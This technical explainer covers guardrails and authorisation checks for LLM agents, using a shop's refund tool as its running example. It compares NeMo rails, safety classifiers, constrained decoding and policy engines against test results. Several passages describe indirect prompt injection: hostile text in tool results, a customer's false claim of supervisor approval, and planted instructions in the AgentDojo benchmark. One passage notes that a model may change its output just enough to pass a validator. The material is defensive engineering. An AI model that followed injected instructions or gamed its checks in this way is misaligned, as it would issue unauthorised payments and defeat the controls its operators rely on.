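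### One message through five kinds of rail

The current toolkit has five kinds of rail, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows the order in which they apply. Suppose a customer writes, "Order A-1042 arrived broken. Please refund the 240 to my card", and then gives the full card number.

*Input rails* receive the message first and can reject or alter it. An input rail might replace the card number with a placeholder, so the number never reaches the model. If an input rail rejects the message, processing stops.

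*Retrieval rails* act on the documents an application looks up to help with its answer. The shop's search might return two passages about damaged goods, one from an internal note that contains a supplier's phone number. A retrieval rail can drop that passage or mask the number before the text enters the prompt.

*Dialogue rails* are the Colang flows. The model turns the message into `request refund`, and the next step in the flow above is to find the order.

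*Execution rails* apply when the flow runs an action, here `find_order` and then `issue_refund`. They can test the action's inputs and outputs.

*Output rails* receive the reply, such as "We have refunded 240 to your card", and can block or change it. The `self check output` flow in NVIDIA's *Built-in Actions* prompts a language model to check the reply and, if the reply fails, has the bot refuse to respond. A sample prompt in NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* contains a company's policy, such as no abusive language, and a yes-or-no question about whether to block the message.

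A developer doesn't have to use all five. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common.

### What the execution rails check

The term "execution rail" has changed meaning. In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues used it for custom Python actions that monitored the model's input and output. The rails they supplied checked facts against a source, looked for made-up statements and moderated harmful content. A developer who reads the 2023 paper today could easily mistake these rails for checks on tool calls.

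In its current documentation, NVIDIA describes execution rails as running immediately before or after an action to control which actions can run and to validate their arguments and results. This definition specifies when a check takes place, but the developer decides what it tests, so a rail checks the refund amount only if someone has written a test for it.

The same applies to permission. Mintlify's *Execution Rails*, an unofficial guide to the toolkit, shows a flow that calls a function named `check_user_permissions` and runs the action only if the check passes. The developer has to write that function and connect it to the organisation's records. In the guide's example, the function receives only the name of the action, so it could stop a clerk from issuing any refund but couldn't allow a refund of 90 and refuse one of 240.

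NVIDIA does supply ready-made checks for tool calls in a separate engine called IORails, which is experimental and off by default. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* distinguishes these checks from Colang's execution rails and specifies them closely. When the model produces a tool call, IORails tests that:

- the call names a tool that the developer declared
- the arguments satisfy that tool's schema
- a tool declared without parameters receives no arguments

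For tools that the model provider runs, such as a built-in web search, the engine checks the tool's type but not its arguments. If the declared schema is invalid, the engine blocks the request.

A second check covers the results that the application sends back to the model. Each result must carry the identifier of an earlier call, no two results in a turn may answer the same call, the tool's name must match, and the content must have an accepted format. These tests compare parts of one request. Since the application resends the whole conversation each time, they can't prove that the payment service returned the result. They also don't test whether the content is true or safe.

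Both checks run as ordinary code, without another model call, and block the request if they hit an error. Neither receives the employee's role. The tool call check overlaps with strict mode, but it can help a shop whose model doesn't offer it.

Two setup mistakes can let an agent move money without the intended checks. A response that contains a tool call but no text skips the output rails, so a refund rule that exists only as an output rail never applies to such a call. A misspelled name in the configuration can also turn off the tool checks, because the software falls back to the default engine and only logs a warning. NVIDIA's `require_iorails=True` setting raises an error instead.

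The third concerns the default engine, where tool results bypass the input rails and are treated as trusted by default. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a customer database returns the words "BOMB ME" as a client's identifier. The words reach the final answer when only input rails are used, but the system typically refuses to respond once output rails are added. An output rail protects the reader of the reply, but it runs after the model has processed the tool result. If the shop's order record contained a false note about the price, the model could still use it in its next refund call.

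### Fixed hazards and written policies

A safety classifier assesses a message or an exchange, and the surrounding software determines how to handle it. Meta's Llama Guard was an early and influential example. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, further trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Because each answer is a single token, an application with access to the model's probabilities can set its own threshold, for example by blocking a message whenever "unsafe" has a probability above 0.3.

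Some classifiers test for a fixed list of hazards. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, checks text against OpenAI's own usage policy. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has set categories such as violence and self-harm, and adds a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe. The developer chooses the categories and trains the classifier on labelled examples of each. A business can start using the classifier at once, but it can't add a category without further training.

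Other classifiers receive a policy, written by the developer in ordinary language, along with each message at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and reasons about the policy before classifying the message. IBM's Granite Guardian comes with predefined risks, and its recent versions also accept a criterion in the developer's own words.

Suppose the shop forbids its agent to promise a refund before the payment has gone through, and the agent writes, "Your 240 will be with you tomorrow." A classifier with a fixed list of hazards should call this safe, because nothing in it is violent, abusive or illegal. The message can be flagged by a classifier that is given the shop's rule, if its input also shows whether the payment went through. The shop can later change the rule by editing its text, without retraining the classifier.

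The division isn't absolute. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers could adapt Llama Guard by putting their own categories in its prompt. The results weren't guaranteed to be reliable, because they depended on how well the model understood the new categories. NeMo's `self check output` also applies a written policy at run time, but it uses a general language model instead of a specialised classifier.

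A written policy costs more to apply and is harder to test. A 1,000-token policy adds ten million input tokens over 10,000 messages, unless the provider can reuse the processed text. Ordinary language is also open to interpretation, so "Don't promise a refund" might or might not cover "you should get your money back soon". The shop would need to collect borderline messages, decide the right answer for each, and rerun them after every edit to the policy.

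The shop could even write its refund limits into the policy and add the employee's role to the input, but a rule in ordinary code compares two numbers more reliably.

### What each method can enforce

The table compares the methods on the refund call and the message that goes with it.

| Method | Can enforce | Cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Any test that the developer attaches as a validator, followed by repair, rejection or a reask | Conditions for which it has no validator or no data |
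| Constrained decoding | The format of completed output: field names, types and, where the engine supports them, patterns and ranges | Completion of the output; correct values |
| Strict function calling | A declared function name and arguments that match the schema | The decision to call the function; the right order or amount |
| NeMo input, retrieval and output rails | Blocking or changing text that fails the developer's test | Reliable verdicts where the test is a prompt to a model; control of a call that arrives without text |
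| NeMo dialogue rails | The next step, once a message has matched a flow | Correct matching, which depends on a language model |
| NeMo execution rails | Any check that the developer writes for the input or result of an action | Refund limits, unless the developer writes that check and supplies the role |
| NeMo's IORails tool checks | Declared tools, valid arguments and results that match earlier calls | True or safe results; limits that depend on the employee |
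| Classifier with fixed hazards | Blocking messages that it scores as one of its hazards | The shop's own rules; freedom from errors |
| Classifier with a run-time policy | Blocking messages that it judges to break the written policy | The same reading of the policy every time; facts missing from its input |

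## How accurate output checks are in tests

Constrained decoding can enforce only the parts of a schema that the engine supports. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from function-calling data, GitHub projects and other real software, and tested six engines on all but the 608 easiest and hardest. A schema counted as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output conformed to it. Each schema got one attempt, so a covered schema could still fail on another output.

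| Engine | Function calls | GitHub schemas, 30–100 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% accepted | under 1% accepted |

The open engines all ran with the same small Llama model, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because its service rejected schemas at the start. When it accepted a function-call schema, the output always conformed to it.

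A rejected schema is easier to deal with than one the engine accepts but only partly enforces. Geng and colleagues also ran the four open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 feature categories. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let invalid output through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 and let invalid output through in 1. If an engine ignored the maximum of 500 in the refund schema, a call for 2,400 could pass without an error, so the shop should also run an ordinary schema validator on the finished call.

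The project that makes Guidance also hosts the benchmark, so Guidance's first place is a vendor's own figure. The engine versions tested date from early 2025. In *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used one of three unsupported keywords, including `multipleOf`, which a shop might use to require a refund in whole cents.

### Format and the quality of answers

A mask changes the probabilities of the tokens that remain, so it could make the answer worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. Let *P* be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* of that answer. As in the five-token example, the mask divides by *Z*ₜ at every step, so the constrained probability is

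*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so the result can't be smaller than *P*.

The proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint, which is false if the shop caps the field at 100 and the customer is owed 240. It also assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, but a developer who wants JSON usually changes the prompt to ask for it, and the model may have to reason inside a JSON field.

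Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. They gave ten models reasoning problems in mathematics, science and logic, plus writing tasks, and asked for plain text or one of four formats. On the reasoning problems, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

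Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a specific format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML, with no similar loss for JSON. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where the constraints describe a correct call as well as its format.

When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same, the mask matched or improved accuracy. Constraints that excluded impossible answers improved it most, by up to 17.4 per cent, but the evidence comes mainly from a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of names. If the model is told there are four names, for instance, the mask allows only four-letter answers.

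Other results conflict. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its score rose from 80.1 per cent to between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent, depending on the engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 25.3 points, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. The schema might explain some of the difference, because Geng and colleagues included a field for reasoning before the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* found that accuracy on GSM8K fell by over 30 per cent when the constraint began too early and cut the reasoning short. A shop should therefore let the model work out the refund before it starts the call, and measure accuracy with its own model and schema.

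### Valid output with wrong values

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) wrote 300 synthetic restaurant orders for a seven-item menu and ran them through four open models, with and without the provider's strict schema mode. Such orders are much like refund calls, since a program acts on both. Every output in strict mode was valid.

| Model, in strict mode | Valid output | Entirely correct | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
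|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. Another said "No dairy for me" but asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and Qwen3 accepted the order. Strict mode reduced the number of wrongly accepted orders for the two smallest models, but it did not significantly change how often the best model was entirely correct.

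Li's results show that a model can produce valid output and still get most orders wrong. Li used only one prompt and scored strictly, counting an omitted default size as an error. The percentages don't predict how a current frontier model would perform in a real restaurant.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, found a similar gap in a larger test of 21 models extracting data from documents. The best model got 83.0 per cent of values exactly right from ordinary text, 67.2 per cent from text scanned from page images, and 23.7 per cent from meeting transcripts. Output from GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 46.9 per cent of its answers were correct in every field. Some of these errors would do no harm, because the scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". The study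 comes from a vendor, JigsawStack, which ranks its own model sixth.

Some wrong values come from formatting, and constrained decoding corrects those. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 hand-made tasks. Without constrained decoding, the share of valid outputs ranged from 79 to 100 per cent across the models. With it, all outputs were valid, and two models that had written prices as text, such as `"4.98"`, wrote the correct numbers. But the smallest model still made only one of the two function calls that another task required, and a different model made both calls but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of an email.

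### Errors of safety classifiers

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compares six guardrail tools in a table that ticks the problems each could address, such as toxicity. The ticks don't show how often a tool is wrong. Recent tests measure both misses, where the classifier passes harmful text, and false alarms, where it flags harmless text. Both matter, because a classifier that flagged every message would have no misses.

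*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 safety classifiers on users' prompts, models' reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B was among the more balanced on prompts, missing 9.58 per cent of unsafe ones and flagging 9.11 per cent of safe ones. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses.

Even a balanced classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and PolyGuard-8B has the same error rates there. If the shop blocked every flagged message, it would stop about 90 harmful messages and about 900 harmless ones from ordinary customers, so only one flagged message in eleven would be harmful.

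A classifier can also behave very differently on different kinds of text. ShieldGemma flagged too much in *TRACE*, but in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) the 27-billion-parameter version flagged only 6 per cent of English prompts about misinformation. The rate was 3 per cent in Urdu, 2 per cent in Nepali and zero in Igbo. Language can explain only a small part of this failure, because the classifier missed 94 per cent of the prompts in English. More likely, it wasn't trained to treat misinformation as a hazard.

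A developer using a commercial service can't always trade false positives for false negatives by moving the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces a dataset for testing guardrails, notes that many services return only a verdict, without a score. People can also evade classifiers on purpose, so error rates measured on ordinary messages may be too low.

### Combining validators and retries

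Suppose the shop runs ten validators on each message, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of good messages. If their errors are independent, a good message passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, so together the validators flag about 18 per cent of good messages. Bringing that down to 2 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent for each validator.

Real validators may make the same mistakes. The combined rate would be 2 per cent if all ten flagged exactly the same good messages, and 20 per cent if no two ever flagged the same one. The shop can find the real figure by running all ten validators on messages it knows are good.

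Misses determine how many bad outputs get through. Suppose 20 per cent of the agent's outputs are bad, and a validator passes 10 per cent of the bad ones and rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. For 1,000 outputs:

| | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| Bad outputs | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 804 | 196 |

Of the 804 accepted outputs, 20 are bad, or about 2.5 per cent. If the shop retries the 196 rejected requests, and each new attempt is independent of the last, about 158 of the new outputs pass, including 4 bad ones. The shop then has about 962 accepted outputs, 24 of them bad, so retrying increases the number of accepted outputs but the share that are bad stays at about 2.5 per cent.

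If some requests are harder than others, retrying can make the accepted outputs worse. Suppose 20 per cent of requests always produce a bad output, the rest always produce a good one, and the validator's errors are independent across attempts. Each retry gives the bad outputs another 10 per cent chance of passing. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is 4.5 per cent after one retry and 6.3 per cent after two.

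A reask with a useful error message could lower the share of bad outputs, but the model may also change the output just enough to pass the validator without making it correct. Teams that use reasks should therefore check a sample of the outputs accepted after a reask, separately from those accepted on the first attempt.

### Added time and cost

Constrained decoding can slow generation or speed it up, depending on the engine. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints. Llama.cpp and Outlines took about 30 milliseconds. Guidance took 6.4, because it can insert text that the schema fully determines, such as a field name, without running the model for each token. Outlines also spent about 3.5 seconds preparing each schema.

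In Chavan's tests, XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4 per cent. Outlines slowed it by 9 to 13 per cent on four of the five models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that JSON constraints slowed vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Checks on finished text range from a fraction of a millisecond to more than half a second. These figures all come from the makers of the checks, who used different hardware and workloads:

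- Rules in ordinary code took 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds on average in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), which used a mock language model to isolate the cost of the rules.
- A classifier that produces a single token took 19 to 25 milliseconds at the median in *Persona Guardrail* (2026). One call in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds, and network time would come on top.
- Classifiers with 1 to 8 billion parameters took 29 to 68 milliseconds in *RealGuard* (2026). Producing a readable explanation for an audit added 218 to 245 milliseconds.
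- A model that checks an agent's steps and writes about 195 tokens each time took 600 milliseconds per check in *StepGuard* (2026). With about four checks per task, that came to 2.5 seconds, or 7 per cent of the total task time.

A customer is unlikely to notice any of these delays on a single refund, but a busy shop also has to pay for the computing. *PGuard* (2026) reports that adding a second large model as a guard raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone. The paper's own guard, which is built into the main model, raised the cost by 3.6 per cent on text.

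Price isn't a reliable guide to quality either. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well general-purpose frontier models apply a policy supplied in the prompt and found that models with similar scores could differ substantially in cost.

### Guarantees for form, estimates for content

The shop can guarantee the form of every refund call it executes by running each finished call through a schema validator and rejecting any that fail. This works even if the decoding engine has gaps. Code can also enforce some rules about content, such as a refund never exceeding the price in the order database, but that guarantee depends on the database being correct.

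No such test exists for whether the vase really arrived broken or whether a reply is insulting. For these, the shop can only estimate how often its checks are wrong by using examples that people have labelled, and the estimate is less certain when there are fewer examples. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly accepted none of Li's 300 orders, but even if those were a random sample of real orders, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 100 wrongly accepted orders a month for a shop that handles 10,000. Li generated the orders from templates, so the error rate with real customers could be higher.

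## How a tool call is authorised before it runs

A refund call for 240 can pass every validator and still exceed the limit of the employee behind it. To enforce the limit, the shop needs a check between the model's proposal and the payment service. The check has five steps:

1. Software intercepts the tool call before anything runs it.
2. The application adds facts from its own records, such as the employee's role and the price of the order.
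3. A policy decision point evaluates the policy for this call and these facts.
4. The application runs the call, asks a person or refuses.
5. It records the decision and, if the call ran, the result.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program that follows this sequence for agents with access to files, commands and outside services.

### Intercepting the call and adding facts

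Agentao turns each tool call into a standard record containing an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and the registered tool the name refers to. If the call is malformed, the model gets an error message and the sequence ends. Otherwise, the identifier links the call to the later decision and result. Calls have to be intercepted first because a check governs only the actions that pass through it.

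The application then adds facts that the model did not write. The shop can take the employee's identity from the login session, her role from the staff records, and the price and any earlier refunds from the order database. These facts shouldn't come from the model, because a customer's message can influence anything the model writes. If `issue_refund` had an argument named `supervisor_approved`, a customer could write "your supervisor already agreed to this", and the model might set the argument to true.

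In an example from Jin and colleagues, a support agent drafts replies to customers, and the software sends a reply only if an argument named `confidence` is at least 0.9. The rule is fixed, but the model supplies the number, so the software will send a wrong reply if the model sets `confidence` to 0.9 or higher.

The facts also have to be current. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that misjudges the situation and orders the shutdown of a critical database server. The command is valid, so the mistake can be found only by checking the real state of the system. In the shop, the model may have read order A-1042 at the start of a long conversation, and a colleague may have refunded it since. The application should therefore query the database again just before the decision.

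### The decision function

Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function with four inputs and three possible outputs:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

- The *tool* is the registered function that the call names. Its entry includes a schema, a flag for tools that only read data and a flag for tools that need confirmation.
- The *arguments* are the values that the model proposed, here order A-1042 and 240.
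- The *state* is what the application knows at that moment, including how much freedom it has given the agent in this session.
- The *policy* is the set of rules in force.

The function has no separate input for the principal, so the shop would have to include the employee's identity and role in the state. Changing the role from clerk to supervisor can then change the output from deny to allow, even when the tool, arguments and policy stay the same.

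Agentao applies its rules in a fixed order. It starts with built-in prohibitions, which no other rule can override. If the session is read-only, it then denies every tool that changes data. Next, it checks the restrictions for the current run, then the host application's rules, where the first match decides, and then the rules for the session's general mode. If no rule matches, Agentao prompts for confirmation when the tool's flag requires it and otherwise allows the call.

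The order of the host's rules therefore matters. Suppose the shop writes "allow refunds" on one line and "deny refunds over 100 for clerks" on the next. The first line matches every refund, so the second never takes effect.

*Agentao* gives a useful, precise description of the sequence but no evidence of how well it works. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the system enforces permissions or how much time it adds.

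### Two languages for agent policies

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a policy language whose rules refer to a tool's name and arguments. In simplified notation, a clerk's policy could be:

```
forbid issue_refund when { 100 < amount },
  fallback request user inspection

allow issue_refund when { amount <= 100 }
```

Progent tests the forbid rules first, regardless of the order in which the rules are written, so a broad allow rule can't override them. It blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is forbidden, the fallback determines whether the software stops the agent, notifies the user or returns an error message to the model. A condition in a rule can compare numbers or test whether a value is on a list or matches a pattern.

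The conditions check a call's arguments, not who requested it, so the shop would need a second policy for supervisors, with 500 instead of 100. The shop's own code would have to load the right policy for each session.

An organisation can also give Progent a general policy that applies to every task. If no rule in that policy matches a tool call, the policy for the current task applies. A shop that wants to cap refunds at 500 for every task should therefore use a forbid rule, such as "forbid refunds above 500". The rule "allow refunds up to 500" doesn't match a refund of 600, so the task's policy could still allow it.

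Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, organise rules around events. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger issue_refund
check exceeds_role_limit
enforce stop
end
```

The rule takes effect when the agent is about to call `issue_refund`. The condition, `exceeds_role_limit`, is a Python function that the developer writes, and it would have to look up the employee's role. If it returns true, the software stops the agent. A rule can instead have the software ask the user, run a different action or make the model reconsider its plan.

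AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so if the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can use the tool. Agentao also allows this, unless the tool's confirmation flag is on or a general rule covers it. Progent blocks the tool until someone writes an allow rule, which is safer, but a forgotten rule can interrupt legitimate work.

### The refund rule in a general engine

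The shop can also use an authorisation engine designed for ordinary applications. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, has rules that name a principal, an action and a resource, with optional conditions. The refund limits take two rules:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"clerk",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };

permit (
  principal in Role::"supervisor",
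  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

The application sends Cedar the employee, the action, the order and a set of further facts called the context, which here contains the amount. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does.

When a clerk requests a refund of 240, the first rule matches the role, but 240 is over its limit of 100. The second rule doesn't match the role. No rule permits the request, so Cedar denies it. When a supervisor makes the same request, the second rule matches the role and 240 is below its limit of 500, so Cedar allows it.

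| Amount | Clerk | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Allow | Allow |
| 240 | Deny | Allow |
| 600 | Deny | Deny |

OpenFGA, an open-source engine, bases authorisation on relationships between people and things. The shop could record that Ana is a supervisor at the Leeds branch and that order A-1042 belongs to that branch. Its permission model would include the rule that a branch's supervisors may refund its orders, and OpenFGA could then determine whether Ana may refund this one. This suits rules about relationships, but the limit on the amount would need an additional condition, with the amount supplied at the time of the request.

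Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages, including Cedar, unsuited to agents, whose behaviour changes. They argue that an agent asked to summarise emails needs different permissions from one asked to book a flight, and may need others once it has read the first email. This objection applies less to the refund limits, which stay the same throughout the conversation.

### Refunds in several parts

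The two Cedar rules have a gap. An agent working for a clerk can refund 100, then another 100, then 40, and each call is within the limit. To close the gap, the application has to add the total already refunded on the order to the context, and the clerk's rule has to test the sum:

```
context.already_refunded + context.amount <= 100
```

After a first refund of 100, a second call for any positive amount now fails.

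This works only if the total is up to date for every decision. A model can produce several tool calls in one response, and Agentao's published procedure decides on all of them before it runs any and updates its state afterwards. Three refund calls in one response would each be checked against an `already_refunded` value of zero. The shop could avoid this by deciding on refunds for the same order one at a time and reserving the amount as soon as it allows a call. Zhou and Zhang identify the same dependency in Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and session history. Its guarantee depends on the system making decisions one at a time.

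### Asking a person and keeping a record

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the application has to decide when to ask a person and whom to ask. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Under their rule, the agent asks the user to confirm unless the recipient is a verified family member. The user owns the money, so her confirmation is enough.

A clerk can't raise her own limit by confirming a refund of 240, because the money belongs to the shop. The shop should send the proposal to a supervisor and evaluate the policy again with the supervisor as principal. The policy would still deny a refund of 600, so the application can refuse it without interrupting anyone.

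If an agent runs overnight, nobody may be available to answer. For such runs, Jin and colleagues have the host application set the agent's permissions in advance and report a failure if the agent can't finish. The shop could hold the refund until morning, provided it repeats the check before paying.

For every call that runs, Agentao's record should contain the decision, the start and the outcome, in that order, each with a time and a session. A denied call gets a decision and an outcome of "cancelled". He and Yu also make the record harder to alter by including in each entry a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Each entry also has a hash of the facts behind the decision, so if the shop keeps those facts, it can later prove which role and price the check used.

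He and Yu tested their design on a prototype for managing cloud servers. Policy rules blocked 93 per cent of the unsafe proposals in their benchmark. A second check, which compares each proposal with the model's stated reason for it, rejected the other 7 per cent. The whole process added a median of 12.4 milliseconds.

### Rules that need judgement

Checking the refund limit requires only an identity and some numbers. If the shop also refuses refunds to customers who broke the item themselves, a person or a system has to interpret the conversation to apply that rule.

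If the shop used only fixed rules, an employee would record the cause of the damage in the order database, and the rule would check that field. Alternatively, a language model could read the conversation and fill in the field with "customer", "courier" or "unknown". A fixed rule would then deny the call, allow it or refer it to a supervisor. The shop could also give a language model the rule in plain English and let it decide whether to allow the call.

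Each of these designs leaves more judgement to the model than the one before, and can handle a wider range of rules. When a model supplies the facts, it can get one wrong, but a manager can find the error in the record and test the model on conversations where the cause is known. When a model judges the whole call, the shop has to test the verdict itself, which can vary between runs.

### Test results for fixed rules

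Most tests of these checks measure resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives agents ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, and plants hostile instructions in the results of their tool calls.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. On Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people reduced the rate to zero.

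In the main tests, GPT-4o also wrote the policies. It based the first policy on the user's request and proposed updates as the agent learned more. Enforcement was fixed, but an attacker could try to influence the updates.

Progent controls this risk with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose the current policy allows refunds of up to 100 on order A-1042. The agent looks up the order and finds a price of 60, and the model proposes lowering the limit to 60. The solver searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. It finds none, so the update only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect at once. If a message claims that head office has approved 240 and the model proposes raising the limit to 240, the solver finds such a call, for example a refund of 150, so the update expands the agent's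 permissions and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions. The main tests approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection came from limiting the agent to what the original request required.

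Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on actions that were dangerous in themselves. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run code for 422 of them. Handwritten rules for those categories flagged 333 of the 422 programs. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but the researchers found that those programs didn't contain the risk in question. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let those run.

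In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The rule writers knew the kinds of risk in advance, so these results show how well rules work against expected dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the robot from a small set of examples, about 96 per cent of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

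### A model that supplies facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract facts and fixed rules to decide whether to allow a tool call. The software gets some facts directly from the system, such as whether the task permits the tool. The model supplies others, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted document, by choosing from a fixed list. Simple logic combines these into further facts.

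The rules then set the limits of the task, always prohibit some actions and attach conditions to others, such as user confirmation. Before deployment, a solver searches every possible combination of facts for any where the rules would allow something that a stated safety requirement forbids. The search can find a gap in the rules, but it can't detect when the model supplies a wrong fact about a real call.

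Zhang and colleagues used AgentDyn as well as AgentDojo. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and less predictable, and sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The researchers developed the rules on half of the attack cases in each benchmark and tested them on the other half. GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, with task completion measured in runs without an attack.

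| Check | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov with rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

ActGov stopped nearly all attacks, but on AgentDojo the agent completed 12 percentage points fewer tasks. That was a large loss for a small gain in security, because only 6.1 per cent of attacks there succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-pro without ActGov. Progent let slightly more attacks through but allowed the agent to complete more tasks. On AgentDyn, Progent blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed about a fifth of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran Progent themselves, and its developers might have configured it differently.

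The last row matters most to a shop that changes its tools or procedures. The agent completed few of the tasks in one benchmark when it used rules developed for the other. No attacks succeeded, but mainly because the rules blocked most unfamiliar actions.

The results don't transfer directly to the refund, because both Progent and ActGov treat the user's request as trustworthy and protect the user from hostile text elsewhere. In the shop, the request comes from a customer, who has no authority over the shop's money. If Progent derived its policy from "please refund my 240", the policy would probably allow a refund of 240. The shop has to derive the limit from the employee's role, and none of these tests measured how well a system does that.

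### A model that judges the call

In November 2026, Google was previewing semantic governance policies, which use a language model to check each tool call that an agent proposes. According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, the model checks the call against the organisation's plain-language rules and against the user's request. If the call fails either check, the software replaces the agent's response with a denial message and logs the verdict with the model's reasons.

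Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives the example of a shop whose rule forbids automated processing of refunds above $75. A customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the judge should reject a call that refunds the full amount. The call matches the customer's request, so comparing the two would not stop it, and the shop depends entirely on the judge's interpretation of the rule.

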